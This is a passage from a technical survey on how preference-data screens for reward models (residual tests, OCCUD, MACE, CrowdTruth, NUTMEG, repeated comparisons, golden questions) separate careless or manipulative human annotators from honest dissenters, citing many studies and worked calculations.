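Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms do tend to err in one direction, giving lower harm ratings. Three language models sorted the requests by subject, and the researchers computed how much each person's ratings varied within a subject. They divided this by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings, so a ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a subject as across all subjects. The ratio correlated at −0.65 with a person's average harm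 rating. The more consistent half of the annotators, who had the lower ratios, rated requests 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

A gap that large can change how a request is classified. If the stricter half gives a request an average of 55, the other half would give it about 42, and the overall average of 48 would fall below a cutoff of 50.

However, the ratio may not measure inconsistency. Li, Mire and colleagues built their dataset from requests written at graded levels of harm, so two requests on the same subject often deserve different ratings. An annotator who gives 90 to every request about child safety and 20 to every request about privacy has a ratio of 0. If they instead gave 90 to the dangerous requests and 20 to the harmless ones within each subject, their ratio would be about 1, assuming both subjects had the same mix. They would be making finer judgements but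 would count as less consistent. The correlation could therefore mean that people who judge by subject are stricter.

Filtering also has a smaller effect than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports that removing high-inconsistency annotators flips the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The two add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from.

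Removing any half of the annotators would change some verdicts. If the share of people who consider a request harmful were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, removing a random half would flip about six of the 150 majorities. Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included many borderline requests, so the number could be higher. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

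### A few bad annotators, or a little from everyone?

The PluriHarms ratios vary smoothly from person to person rather than dividing into a good group and a bad one. Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explain almost none of the variation. In their statistical model, differences between people account for about 11% of the variance, differences between subjects for about 51%, and the remainder for about 37%. Even if the ratio is an imperfect measure of inconsistency, removing the people with the highest averages would leave most of the variation.

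Ghafouri and colleagues make a related objection to models with a reliability parameter for each annotator. Such a model would give too much weight to someone's random clicks on small talk and too little to the same person's careful judgements of medical advice. They also argue that developers should discard an answer with no preference behind it, but that an answer that depends on wording may still be useful if the developer keeps the wording fixed.

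### Does practice reduce errors?

Cheng and colleagues assume that human errors fade over time. They cite behavioural studies of how people balance trying new options against choosing familiar ones, and recommender-system research in which users gradually learn their own tastes. An annotator who judges answers for a developer is doing a different job.

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) offers a more direct comparison. It examined workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, using three large datasets of image descriptions, question answering and yes-or-no checks. Workers who completed many tasks kept a steady percentage of correct answers, although the researchers had expected fatigue to lower quality. The quality of workers' first few tasks strongly predicted the quality of their later ones.

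In the fading-error model, a constant error corresponds to ρ = 1. The total error then grows in proportion to the number of labels, and so does the lower bound on regret. The study's tasks had correct answers, unlike many preference comparisons, and people who complete many tasks may be steadier than those who leave sooner. Even so, the study is a reason not to count on practice to lower the error rate.

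Steady quality would help with screening because a developer could judge annotators by their first hundred or so labels, which is about how many the residual test needs to detect a random clicker.

### Which assumption fails

Ordinary carelessness first breaks the assumption that total corruption is small. Suppose sound annotators pick the better answer 70% of the time. An adversary would have to flip at least 20 of every 100 labels to lower that to 50%, the rate of a random clicker. A random clicker with 184 labels, the MultiPref average, is thus equivalent to about 37 flips. Six such people among the 227 annotators would exceed the dataset's tolerance of about 205 flips.

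All 227 annotators together could reach the same total by clicking at random on just one pair in 40, which would produce about 209 flips. At one pair in ten, they would produce about 840, four times the tolerance. A dataset a hundred times larger with the same error rate would have 84,000 flips and a tolerance of about 2,050, so the number of flips would be about 41 times the tolerance.

When errors are spread this widely, the assumption that they come from a few people fails too. If every annotator clicks at random one time in ten, each picks the better answer 68% of the time instead of 70%. A reward model trained on their labels learns to predict that 68% rate, so nobody's residuals look unusual. OCCUD has the same difficulty, because someone who errs as often and in the same way as the rest of the group has a preference estimate close to the group's. Repeating items could reveal some of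 these errors, because each person's answers can be compared with their own earlier ones.

Random clicks are far from the worst case, so exceeding the budget doesn't mean the reward model is bad. A habit that many annotators share is more dangerous. Suppose that on one pair in ten, everyone picks the longer answer without reading. If length doesn't affect quality, the longer of two equally good answers then wins 55% of the time. The reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.2 higher, and more labels from the same people only make that estimate more precise.

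## Can a screen tell honest dissent from corruption?

A dissenter answers sincerely, so a developer who wants to learn what people think has no reason to correct the dissenter's labels. But the residual test and OCCUD both measure how far a person departs from a model of other people, so they can flag sincere disagreement as corruption.

### Dissent written as corruption

In the model of Wang and colleagues, corruption is an amount c added to a normal reward, xᵀθ plus noise. Suppose most people share the preference vector θ and a dissenter's vector is θ + Δ. The dissenter's reward is

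xᵀ(θ + Δ) + noise = xᵀθ + noise + xᵀΔ

An annotator whose tastes are steady but differ from the majority's by Δ is normal under the theory. The same annotator can also be described as following the majority reward with a corruption of c = xᵀΔ. Both descriptions produce exactly the same feedback, so no test that uses the feedback alone can distinguish them.

The corruption in the second description grows in proportion to the number of responses. With 50 features, items of length 1 spread evenly in all directions and a Δ of length 0.5, xᵀΔ has an average size of about 0.057. A dissenter who gives 1,000 responses therefore appears to add about 57 units of corruption. In a run of a million rounds with 1,000 users, 100 such dissenters would add about 5,700 units, more than five times the theory's recommended tolerance of √T, or 1,000.

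A known corruption budget, C, could in principle help tell honest dissent from corruption. If one person's apparent corruption exceeds C, at least part of it must be taste. But with C set to 1,000, this dissenter would have to give about 17,600 responses to exceed it.

The same applies to preference labels, with label flips in place of c. If the majority's scores for a pair differ by 1, a majority annotator picks the first answer 73% of the time. A dissenter whose scores differ by 1 in the other direction picks it 27% of the time. An adversary would have to flip at least 46 of every 100 majority labels to turn them into this dissenter's labels.

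### An honest person who fails the test

Suppose most annotators agree with the pooled reward model on 70% of pairs, and an honest dissenter agrees on 55%. Someone with majority tastes who flips a random share f of their labels agrees on 0.7 − 0.4f of pairs, which equals 55% when f is 37.5%. Both people therefore have the same expected number of agreements in the residual test. In a screen of 500 annotators, the test has an 80% chance of flagging either of them after about 200 labels.

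An adversary who chose the flips well could produce the same agreement rate with only 15 flips per 100 labels. Even counting only 15 flips per 100, eight such dissenters with an average number of labels each would exceed MultiPref's tolerance of about 205 flips.

The test can easily catch more dissenters than manipulators. The earlier example had 500 annotators with 200 labels each, including 25 manipulators who flipped one label in five, and the test caught about 3 of the manipulators. If 25 of the other annotators were dissenters who agreed with the model 55% of the time, the test would also flag about 20 of them, and nearly nine out of ten people on the developer's list would be honest.

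Breaking the residuals down by subject helps distinguish dissent from random flipping. A random flipper agrees about 55% of the time on every subject, provided the subjects are equally difficult. A dissenter with the same overall rate might agree 70% of the time on most subjects and 30% on those where they oppose the majority, if those subjects make up 37.5% of their work. But a saboteur who reverses every label on the same subjects produces the second pattern too.

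### What grouping by taste can repair

The solution in bandit theory is to compare annotators only with others who share their tastes. Suppose 75 of 500 annotators hold the same minority view and give 200 labels each. Their 15,000 labels may be enough to fit a separate reward model. If they agree with that model 70% of the time, their residuals look normal and the test no longer flags them.

The group is hard to find. If two dissenters oppose the majority on the same 37.5% of comparisons, their residuals have a correlation of about 0.15. By the calculation used earlier for colluding annotators, a developer who screened all pairs of annotators would need about 1,440 shared comparisons to detect that correlation, but each annotator in this example labels only 200. Pooling evidence across many people could reduce that number, but three dissenters with 600 labels between them would still be hard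 to find and even harder to model.

OCCUD can also flag dissenters as corrupt before the grouping step separates them. Its companion algorithm, RCLUB-WCU, removes a dissenter from the majority's group by deleting links, which takes more evidence than flagging. In an example with 1,000 users in groups of 100, 50 features, λ = 1 and δ = 0.01, OCCUD's threshold for flagging a user is about 1.1 after 20,000 responses per user. The cutoff for deleting a link, calculated from the proof's error bounds, is about 2.7. It is higher because deleting a link depends on comparing two individuals' estimates, and the cutoff has to allow for corruption in each. Both figures assume evenly varied items and full weights.

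A dissenter whose preference vector is 1.5 away from the majority's would therefore be on OCCUD's list while still linked to the majority. The links would last until each user had given about 65,000 responses. The theorem on false accusations doesn't cover this period because it applies only once every user is grouped correctly.

Someone whose taste is unique but consistent may eventually end up in a group of one. OCCUD then compares them only with themselves, so it does not flag them.

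A saboteur who reverses every reward behaves exactly like a person with the preference vector −θ, so a screen that groups annotators by preference can't tell them apart. Several saboteurs who promote the same product in the same way can also form a group and make one another look normal. Finer grouping therefore reduces false accusations but also protects consistent manipulators.

### Small differences within a group

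People in the same group rarely have identical tastes. In the model from *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), group members share a preference vector, but each person's expected reward can deviate from the vector's prediction by up to ε*.

These deviations limit how finely any grouping can work. The smallest distance between two preference vectors that an algorithm can reliably detect is

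ζ = 2ε*√(2/λ̃)

where λ̃ is again a lower limit on the variety of the items shown. With 50 features, λ̃ is at most 0.02, so ζ is at least 20ε*. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and deviate by up to 0.05, ζ is at least 1, half the largest possible distance between two users. With deviations of 0.1, even users with opposite vectors are at the limit.

Small differences can also add up along a chain of links. If A is within ζ of B, and B is within ζ of C, then A and C may be 2ζ apart, yet an algorithm that groups everyone connected by links would pool their feedback. Wang, Liu and colleagues avoid this by grouping each user only with direct neighbors. They also loosen the deletion rule so that small deviations don't separate people.

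The method leaves a loss that more data can't remove. Its regret bound contains a term proportional to ε*T, and some loss of order ε*T√d is provably unavoidable. With ε* = 0.05 and d = 50 features, that is about 0.35 per round, ignoring constant factors.

The paper doesn't include corrupted users. If OCCUD made the same allowance for small differences, its threshold after 20,000 responses would rise from about 1.1 to at least 2.1. No two preference vectors can be more than 2 apart, so the test would hardly ever flag anyone.

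### The same problem among computers

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in distributed learning, where many computers, called workers, train a shared model. Each worker sends a central server updates based on its own data, but a few "Byzantine" workers may send anything.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) considers a worker whose updates look very different from the rest. The worker may be malicious, in which case the server should ignore it, or it may hold rare and valuable data. The paper argues that the server can't distinguish the two cases, and uses this to derive a lower bound on the error of any method.

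Suppose nine workers report 0 and one reports 1, and the server has to estimate the average of the honest reports. The right answer is 0 if the worker reporting 1 is malicious and 0.1 if that worker is honest. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any answer it gives is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. Having the workers repeat their reports a thousand times wouldn't help. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses the same kind of proof, building two problems with different solutions on which a robust method gives the same result.

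The error shrinks if honest workers can't differ much. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) states that meaningful guarantees are impossible unless those differences are bounded. For annotators, the developer would have to decide in advance how far an honest person's tastes may differ from the average. Suppose the developer allows honest agreement rates from 60% to 80%. The dissenter at 55% still fails the screen, while a manipulator who flips a quarter of their labels agrees on 60% of pairs and passes.

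These theorems are about the trained model's worst-case error, not about identifying corrupt workers. They also assume that the server has only the workers' reports. A developer can collect other information about annotators, and the theorems don't rule out using it to tell honest dissent from corruption.

### How many genuine annotators disagree with the majority

Dissent would matter less for screening if it were rare. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual annotators with the majority vote on eight labelling tasks. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

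κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 70% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.4. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less.

For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. On a task that asked whether texts were positive or negative, agreement was very low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. A strict cutoff would remove all of these people, about a third of the annotators on each task. The datasets don't identify spammers, so some of them may have worked carelessly, but it would be surprising if they all had.

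Such a cutoff may also affect some social groups more than others. On the second task, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Scores varied much more within each group, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27. If the scores were normally distributed, a cutoff of 0.1 would remove about 11% of White annotators and 16% of Black annotators. Prabhakaran and colleagues found the difference in average kappa statistically significant, but the degrees of freedom they reported imply about 2,390 annotators instead of 1,481, so the significance is uncertain.

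### A study with real spammers

To find out whom a filter removes, researchers need data in which someone has identified the spammers by other means. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. They rejected MultiPref and HelpSteer2, among others, because neither labels spammers.

The first usable dataset is DICES-350, which Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how views of safety vary (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In its 350 conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The second is Huang, Fleisig and Klein's survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about their jobs (*Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, 2023).

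| | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Items answered by everyone | 350 conversations | 16 questions |
| Answer scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| Basis of the marks | Manual quality review, with criteria such as very little time spent or one label for every conversation | Two researchers read the written answers |

In the survey, the researchers looked for written answers that were incoherent, copied from the question or identical across several responses, and for numbers in reply to questions that didn't ask for any. These marks don't depend on how a person used the rating scale. On DICES-350, by contrast, annotators could be marked for giving every conversation the same label. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of marks may contain errors.

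They tested three ways of scoring annotators from their labels alone:

- MACE assumes that each annotator gives the true answer with some probability, called competence, and otherwise draws an answer from a personal spamming habit, such as "always No". It estimates the true answers, the competences and the habits together.
- CrowdTruth multiplies two scores, one for a person's similarity to other annotators and one for their similarity to the combined label. Disagreement counts for less on items that divide everyone, and for more with annotators whose own scores are high.
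- The third method averages a person's kappa with every other annotator.

For each method, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators, a few more at a time. They measured accuracy as the share of all annotators whom the method correctly classified as spammers or genuine annotators.

### Whom the filters removed

A filter that removes nobody is 85% accurate on DICES-350 and 81% accurate on the survey, because most participants are genuine. Removing a spammer raises accuracy by as much as removing a genuine participant lowers it, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

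On DICES-350, MACE and average kappa met this standard as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. CrowdTruth soon fell below it. Accuracy was highest when the filters removed about 2–4% of annotators, or at most five of the 123. Even if all five were among the 19 spammers, 14 spammers would remain.

On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. At every cutoff, each filter wrongly removed at least one genuine participant for every spammer it caught. A filter could still have done better than picking people at random, since only 19% of random picks would be spammers.

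Fleisig and colleagues also compared each item's average label after filtering with the average from genuine annotators. On the survey, the gap between the two averages changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of participants, but grew once they removed more. On DICES-350, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods. CrowdTruth also reduced the variety of answers most, as measured by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are evenly spread. CrowdTruth makes allowance for divisive items, but this did not protect minority views.

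Most spammers were hard to find because their scores and the variety of their answers resembled those of genuine annotators. The few who stood out, mainly on DICES-350, varied their answers unusually little. This is partly because the DICES-350 reviewers identified spammers by looking for people who used a single label. Still, the result contradicts the assumption behind agreement filters that bad annotators answer more randomly than good ones.

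### Why a fixed answer can look reliable

The researchers then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. When the simulated spammers clicked at random, all three methods detected them well, and accuracy peaked when the number of people removed equaled the number of spammers. When the simulated spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, removing people by average kappa or CrowdTruth was never better than removing nobody. MACE found every spammer on DICES-350 but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it matched MACE's estimate of the truth almost perfectly.

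Simple agreement gives a higher score to an annotator who always picks the most common answer than to a genuine one. Suppose 70% of genuine annotators answer "No" to each item and 30% answer "Yes". Two genuine annotators agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but someone who always answers "No" agrees with a genuine annotator 70% of the time.

Kappa corrects for how common "No" answers are, but it doesn't protect dissenters. A spammer who always gives the same answer has a kappa of exactly 0 with anyone whose answers vary. A dissenter who tends to say "Yes" where others say "No", and "No" where they say "Yes", has a negative kappa with them. A filter that removes the lowest-scoring annotators first would therefore remove the dissenter before the spammer.

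### From ratings to choices

Pairwise comparison makes it easier to catch annotators who always choose the same side. If the developer shuffles the order of each pair, "left" can't become the popular answer the way "No" can to a yes-or-no question.

Other shortcuts tend to produce the popular answer. If the reward model favors the longer answer on 80% of pairs, someone who always picks the longer one agrees with the model 80% of the time, while a sound annotator might agree 70% of the time. The residual test would flag this person only if the developer also looked for unusually high agreement. Developers normally look for low agreement, which is where a dissenter who dislikes long answers would show up.

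The filters would also have much less evidence in a preference dataset. In both of Fleisig and colleagues' datasets, every participant answered every item, so the researchers could compare each person with all the others. MultiPref has four labels per pair, and most preference datasets have fewer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of posts labelled for hate speech, notes that three annotators per post are too few to separate a real difference in standards from noise. If three reliable annotators each pick the better answer 70% of the time, they will split two to one on 63% of pairs even though none of them is a dissenter.

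The 2–4% figure may not hold for preference labels, because it depends on how many spammers are obvious, which nobody has measured for such labels. In MultiPref, it would correspond to five to nine people. The more general finding, that agreement filters discard genuine minority opinions once they have removed the obvious spammers, should apply wherever honest people often disagree.

### Why people disagree about AI answers

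Annotators often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, excluding cases in which everyone had at most a slight preference. The HelpSteer2 figure is based on all the original annotations, including those its developers had filtered out.

The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and listed the likely causes. A disagreement can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%.

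| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI system is able to do | 4% | 4% |
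| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Differences in style are the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref pair, two responses answer whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. Preferring either is reasonable. People also disagree when the task is unclear. Given the request "pretend you are a postgresql server", one response describes the database software and the other acts as the server.

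Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites their work as showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of cases. But the last row of the table counts disagreements over faults in the AI's answers, such as false statements, and doesn't measure how often annotators made mistakes. One annotator may have missed the fault, or both may have noticed it and weighed it differently.

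The list also has no category for an annotator who clicked without reading. If someone picks at random between a long answer and a short one, a researcher reading the pair later can plausibly attribute the disagreement to length. The three researchers who classified new examples agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.6. The table is good evidence that honest people had reasons to disagree about these pairs, but it can't show how much of the disagreement came from bad work.

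Looking at many choices by the same person helps separate honest dissent from corruption. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared stories written by AI systems, both overall and on separate qualities. They often disagreed about which story was better, but for six of them, the overall choice matched their own judgement of one particular quality well, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. Some gave more weight to clear narrative, for example, and others to emotional immediacy.

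Random clicking would not produce kappas that high. The result could partly reflect readers who chose a favorite first and then rated its qualities to match. A manipulator who followed a steady rule would look equally coherent. The study is therefore evidence against carelessness, but it could not rule out a strategic annotator.

Screening is also difficult because ordinary reward models don't identify the pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two answers' scores predicts strong disagreement among annotators. For Bradley–Terry models, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predict a range of scores for each answer did better, at 0.58 to 0.65.

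A residual test that relies on an ordinary reward model can penalize people for the pairs they happen to receive. Suppose annotators split evenly on each of 100 pairs, but the model gives one response in each pair a 75% chance of being preferred. Someone with typical tastes who labels all 100 will choose that response about 50 times instead of the predicted 75. Their z-score would be about −5.8, so the test would flag them.

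The cause of a disagreement also determines what the developer should do about it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes disagreement that would shrink if annotators had more context, expertise or time from disagreement that would remain. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) distinguishes four causes: annotators who didn't follow the instructions, incomplete instructions, items that lack the necessary information, and judgements that depend on personal values. It recommends filtering annotators for the first, and improving the instructions or the set of labels for incomplete instructions and value judgements.

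An annotator who carefully follows incomplete instructions can still look corrupt. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Someone who reads the word differently from most other annotators still answers consistently, so repeating items would not expose the misunderstanding. Their residuals would look like a dissenter's, although they might have agreed with the majority if the developer had specified the intended meaning.

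## What further evidence separates bad work from honest disagreement?

Agreement filters remove genuine annotators along with bad ones, but researchers still drop people for low agreement alone. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one annotator whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. Someone in a group of six will have the lowest agreement even if everyone works carefully. Among the five who stayed, 63% of the disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice, so the sixth may just have called ties by a different standard.

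To find out why an annotator stands out, a developer can check which group they belong to, whether their answers are consistent with each other, whether they get obvious questions right, and what reasons they give.

### Comparing people with their own group

MACE, one of the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested, assumes that each item has one true answer, whereas *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes one for each group of annotators. NUTMEG keeps MACE's model of spamming, in which each annotator has a competence θ, but θ is now the probability that the annotator gives their group's true answer instead of following a personal spamming habit.

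Suppose four people from the majority call a message harmless and one person from a minority calls it offensive. MACE treats the minority label as a probable error and lowers its estimate of that person's competence. Under NUTMEG, if that person has θ = 0.8 and otherwise picks one of the two answers at random, they give their group's answer 90% of the time. Their label is then 9-to-1 evidence that the minority finds the message offensive.

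Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, split 80/20 between a majority and a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. Each item received five labels, so each annotator gave about 17. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the share of spam rose from 0 to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers fell by 4.2 points on average.

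The averages cover runs in which the two groups disagreed on anywhere from none to all of the items. A method that assumes one correct label per item will misjudge the minority when the groups disagree on most items, so NUTMEG's advantage should be smaller for groups that usually agree. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when there was little of it, which on real data could lead it to treat some bad labels as a minority view.

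Smaller groups need more labels per item. In a second simulation, with 10% spam and disagreement on a fifth of the items, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a minority of 45 annotators, but a minority of 15 would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. The 92% is less impressive than it seems, because assigning the majority's answers to the minority would have been right on about 80% of items. In a dataset like MultiPref, with four labels per pair, a minority of 10% would have no label on about two thirds of the pairs if the developer assigned annotators at random.

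Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators who had stated their age, race, gender and education. They trained classifiers to predict each group's labels, then compared the predictions with labels from new annotators. On politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted better than those trained on labels from majority voting, labels from MACE or the raw labels. On offensiveness there was no significant difference. Nobody had marked the spammers in these data, so the test doesn't measure how well NUTMEG detects bad work.

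NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group in advance, which means collecting personal data, and the groups have to be the right ones. *Who and What?* (2026) found that differences between individuals on particular items may explain more of the variation in labels than annotators' characteristics do. NUTMEG still misclassifies dissenters as spammers if their views are unusual within their own demographic group. Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could form groups from annotators' behavior, but they didn't test this, and saboteurs could hide in such groups, as they do when annotators are grouped by taste.

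### Predicting people from their own labels

*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) checks each annotator's labels against their other labels, not against other people's. It gives a language model ten of an annotator's labels as examples and asks it to predict the rest. Each annotator's score is F1, which combines the share of predicted "offensive" labels that are right with the share of the annotator's actual "offensive" labels that the model finds. The method treats annotators below a cutoff as inconsistent and removes them.

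Dutta and colleagues used two collections of online comments rated for offensiveness. One was a sample of 20,000 comments from several websites, and the other had 2,338 YouTube comments about American cable news, rated by 726 people. At a cutoff of 0.45, the method removed about 30% of the annotators in the first collection and 45% in the second. Those shares are well above the 15% and 19% of participants that reviewers marked as spammers in the two studies Fleisig and colleagues used.

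The scores are also noisy. In the first collection, the same five people rated each set of 20 comments, so someone who rated a single set leaves only ten labels to predict. If four of those ten are "offensive" and the model finds two of them, with one false positive, F1 is 0.57. If it finds only one, with the same false positive, F1 drops to 0.33 and the annotator is excluded.

After removing the inconsistent annotators, the researchers had the same language model predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. On the first collection, the model scored 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.64 to 0.67 after filtering with CrowdTruth. On the second, it scored 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.44 to 0.45. But the researchers recalculated the combined labels from the remaining annotators. Removing annotators whom a model predicts badly should leave labels that it predicts well, whether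 or not those annotators worked carelessly.

In one of the paper's examples of inconsistency, an annotator marked one comment as offensive and another as not offensive, although both said the government shouldn't control abortion. The comment marked offensive also expressed disapproval of abortion, and the other insulted the religious right. A firm supporter of abortion rights could have given both labels sincerely.

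ARTICLE should usually avoid flagging dissenters, since a steady minority view is predictable. For the same reason, it should usually miss a saboteur who reverses every label or someone who always gives the same answer. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no robust way to tell justified disagreement from real inconsistency. They tested it only on offensive speech, not on preference labels.

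### Repeated and reworded comparisons

A more direct check of consistency is to show people the same pair twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out what this reveals. Suppose an annotator does the task properly with probability η and otherwise guesses. On a repeated pair they give the same answer with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ is the chance that even a careful person effectively guesses the second time. A random clicker repeats their choice 50% of the time, and a careful person with δ = 0.1 does so 95% of the time.

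The alternative is to have an expert label the same pairs. On three of the four preference datasets in the paper, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of a person's labels to distinguish full effort from a lower level with reasonable confidence, even with the best possible test. The paper points out that a company able to pay for that many checks could hire the experts as annotators instead. Its formulas imply that a repeated pair is more informative than an expert's check if careful annotators agree with their own earlier choices more often than they agree with the expert.

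δ may not be as small as the researchers expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The scale had a middle option, so some of the changes may have been to "about the same". If all ten people were careful, 68% corresponds to a δ of 0.64.

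The number of repeats a developer needs depends heavily on this figure. The middle column of the table uses the same standard as the residual test, a 5% chance of any false alarm among 500 people. The last column allows a 5% chance of wrongly failing one person already under suspicion. Both standards give an 80% chance of catching a random clicker.

| How often careful people repeat their choice | Repeats per person, screening 500 people | Repeats for one suspect |
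|---|---|---|
| 68% | About 143 | About 44 |
| 74% | About 73 | About 23 |
| 90% | 21 | 8 |

Partial carelessness is much harder to detect. Catching one suspect who guesses on a fifth of the pairs takes 16 repeats if careful people never contradict themselves, but about 1,060 if careful people repeat their choice 68% of the time.

Some projects use far fewer repeats. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) had participants judge 20 of 1,800 scenarios twice and used each person's consistency directly as the weight on their labels. If each repeat were a single choice between two answers, 20 repeats would leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points in each person's consistency score. RobotEQ gets more data from each scenario because participants judge several possible actions. With two options, though, someone clicking at random would be consistent about half the time and get a weight of about 0.5, even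 though their labels are worthless. Subtracting the 50% expected by chance would fix this.

Developers can also vary the repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues propose separate scores for exact repeats, reworded versions, pairs shown in the opposite order and different items about the same value. Someone who always clicks left passes every exact repeat but contradicts themselves whenever the order changes. Rewording tests whether a judgement depends on surface details. In a small survey with reworded prompts, about 13% of annotators gave inconsistent scores to equivalent content.

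The same data can show when the comparison itself is flawed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the developer revise or exclude a pair if many people contradict themselves on it. They acknowledge that full testing is expensive and recommend small sets of repeats, but don't say how many are worth paying for. Repeats also can't expose a saboteur who answers consistently.

### Questions with known answers

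A golden question is one whose answer the developer already knows, hidden among ordinary work. Liu and colleagues combine their model of effort with a theory of pay. The developer offers base pay plus a bonus for passing the golden questions. It can't see the annotator's effort, θ, and the annotator chooses the θ that best balances expected pay against the burden of working carefully.

If the test didn't affect how hard annotators worked, the chance of a wrong result would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But someone who would pass comfortably can work less hard, until passing is no longer certain. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and so does the company's loss from being unable to see effort directly. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces that loss by a factor of about 2.4. Paying in proportion to the score would reduce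 it by a factor of four, but would give the company less control over how much effort people choose.

The theory implies that golden questions should look like ordinary ones and have answers that are certain. Liu and colleagues find them by selecting the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of six preference datasets, the model matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

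They tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, who were each asked to choose the safer of two responses in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were golden questions. For half of the participants, these looked like any other comparison, and for the rest they included an instruction such as "Please select Response 2". The table shows accuracy on the other seven comparisons.

| Type of golden question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Difference |
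|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the groups better, but only by about 4 points. With seven comparisons per person, that difference has a standard error of at least 5 points from chance alone. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that golden questions carry some information than that one type is better. Even the people who got a golden question wrong were right on 81% of the rest, so a single wrong answer is a poor reason to dismiss anyone.

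Golden questions work only if honest people agree on the answer. One of the paper's examples of an unsuitable question asks for the history of the bed and offers two similar essays. If honest people split evenly on such a pair, a careful annotator scores no better than someone clicking at random. If 90% of honest people prefer the expected answer to each of ten questions, only 35% will give all ten expected answers, and dissenters will fail most often.

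A reward model's confidence doesn't guarantee that people agree on which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't give smaller score gaps to pairs that divide people. It would be safer to use pairs on which many annotators with different backgrounds have already agreed.

Very easy questions also miss some careless people. Liu and colleagues used golden questions on which a reward model gave the better answer a probability above 0.9999, a score gap of about 9.2. In the version of the effort model where low effort shrinks the score gaps, an annotator with θ = 0.5 still gets 99% of such questions right. A saboteur who targets a single subject can also answer every obvious question honestly. If there are only a few golden questions, annotators may learn to recognize them, so Liu and colleagues recommend using between a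 few tens and a hundred.

### Asking for reasons

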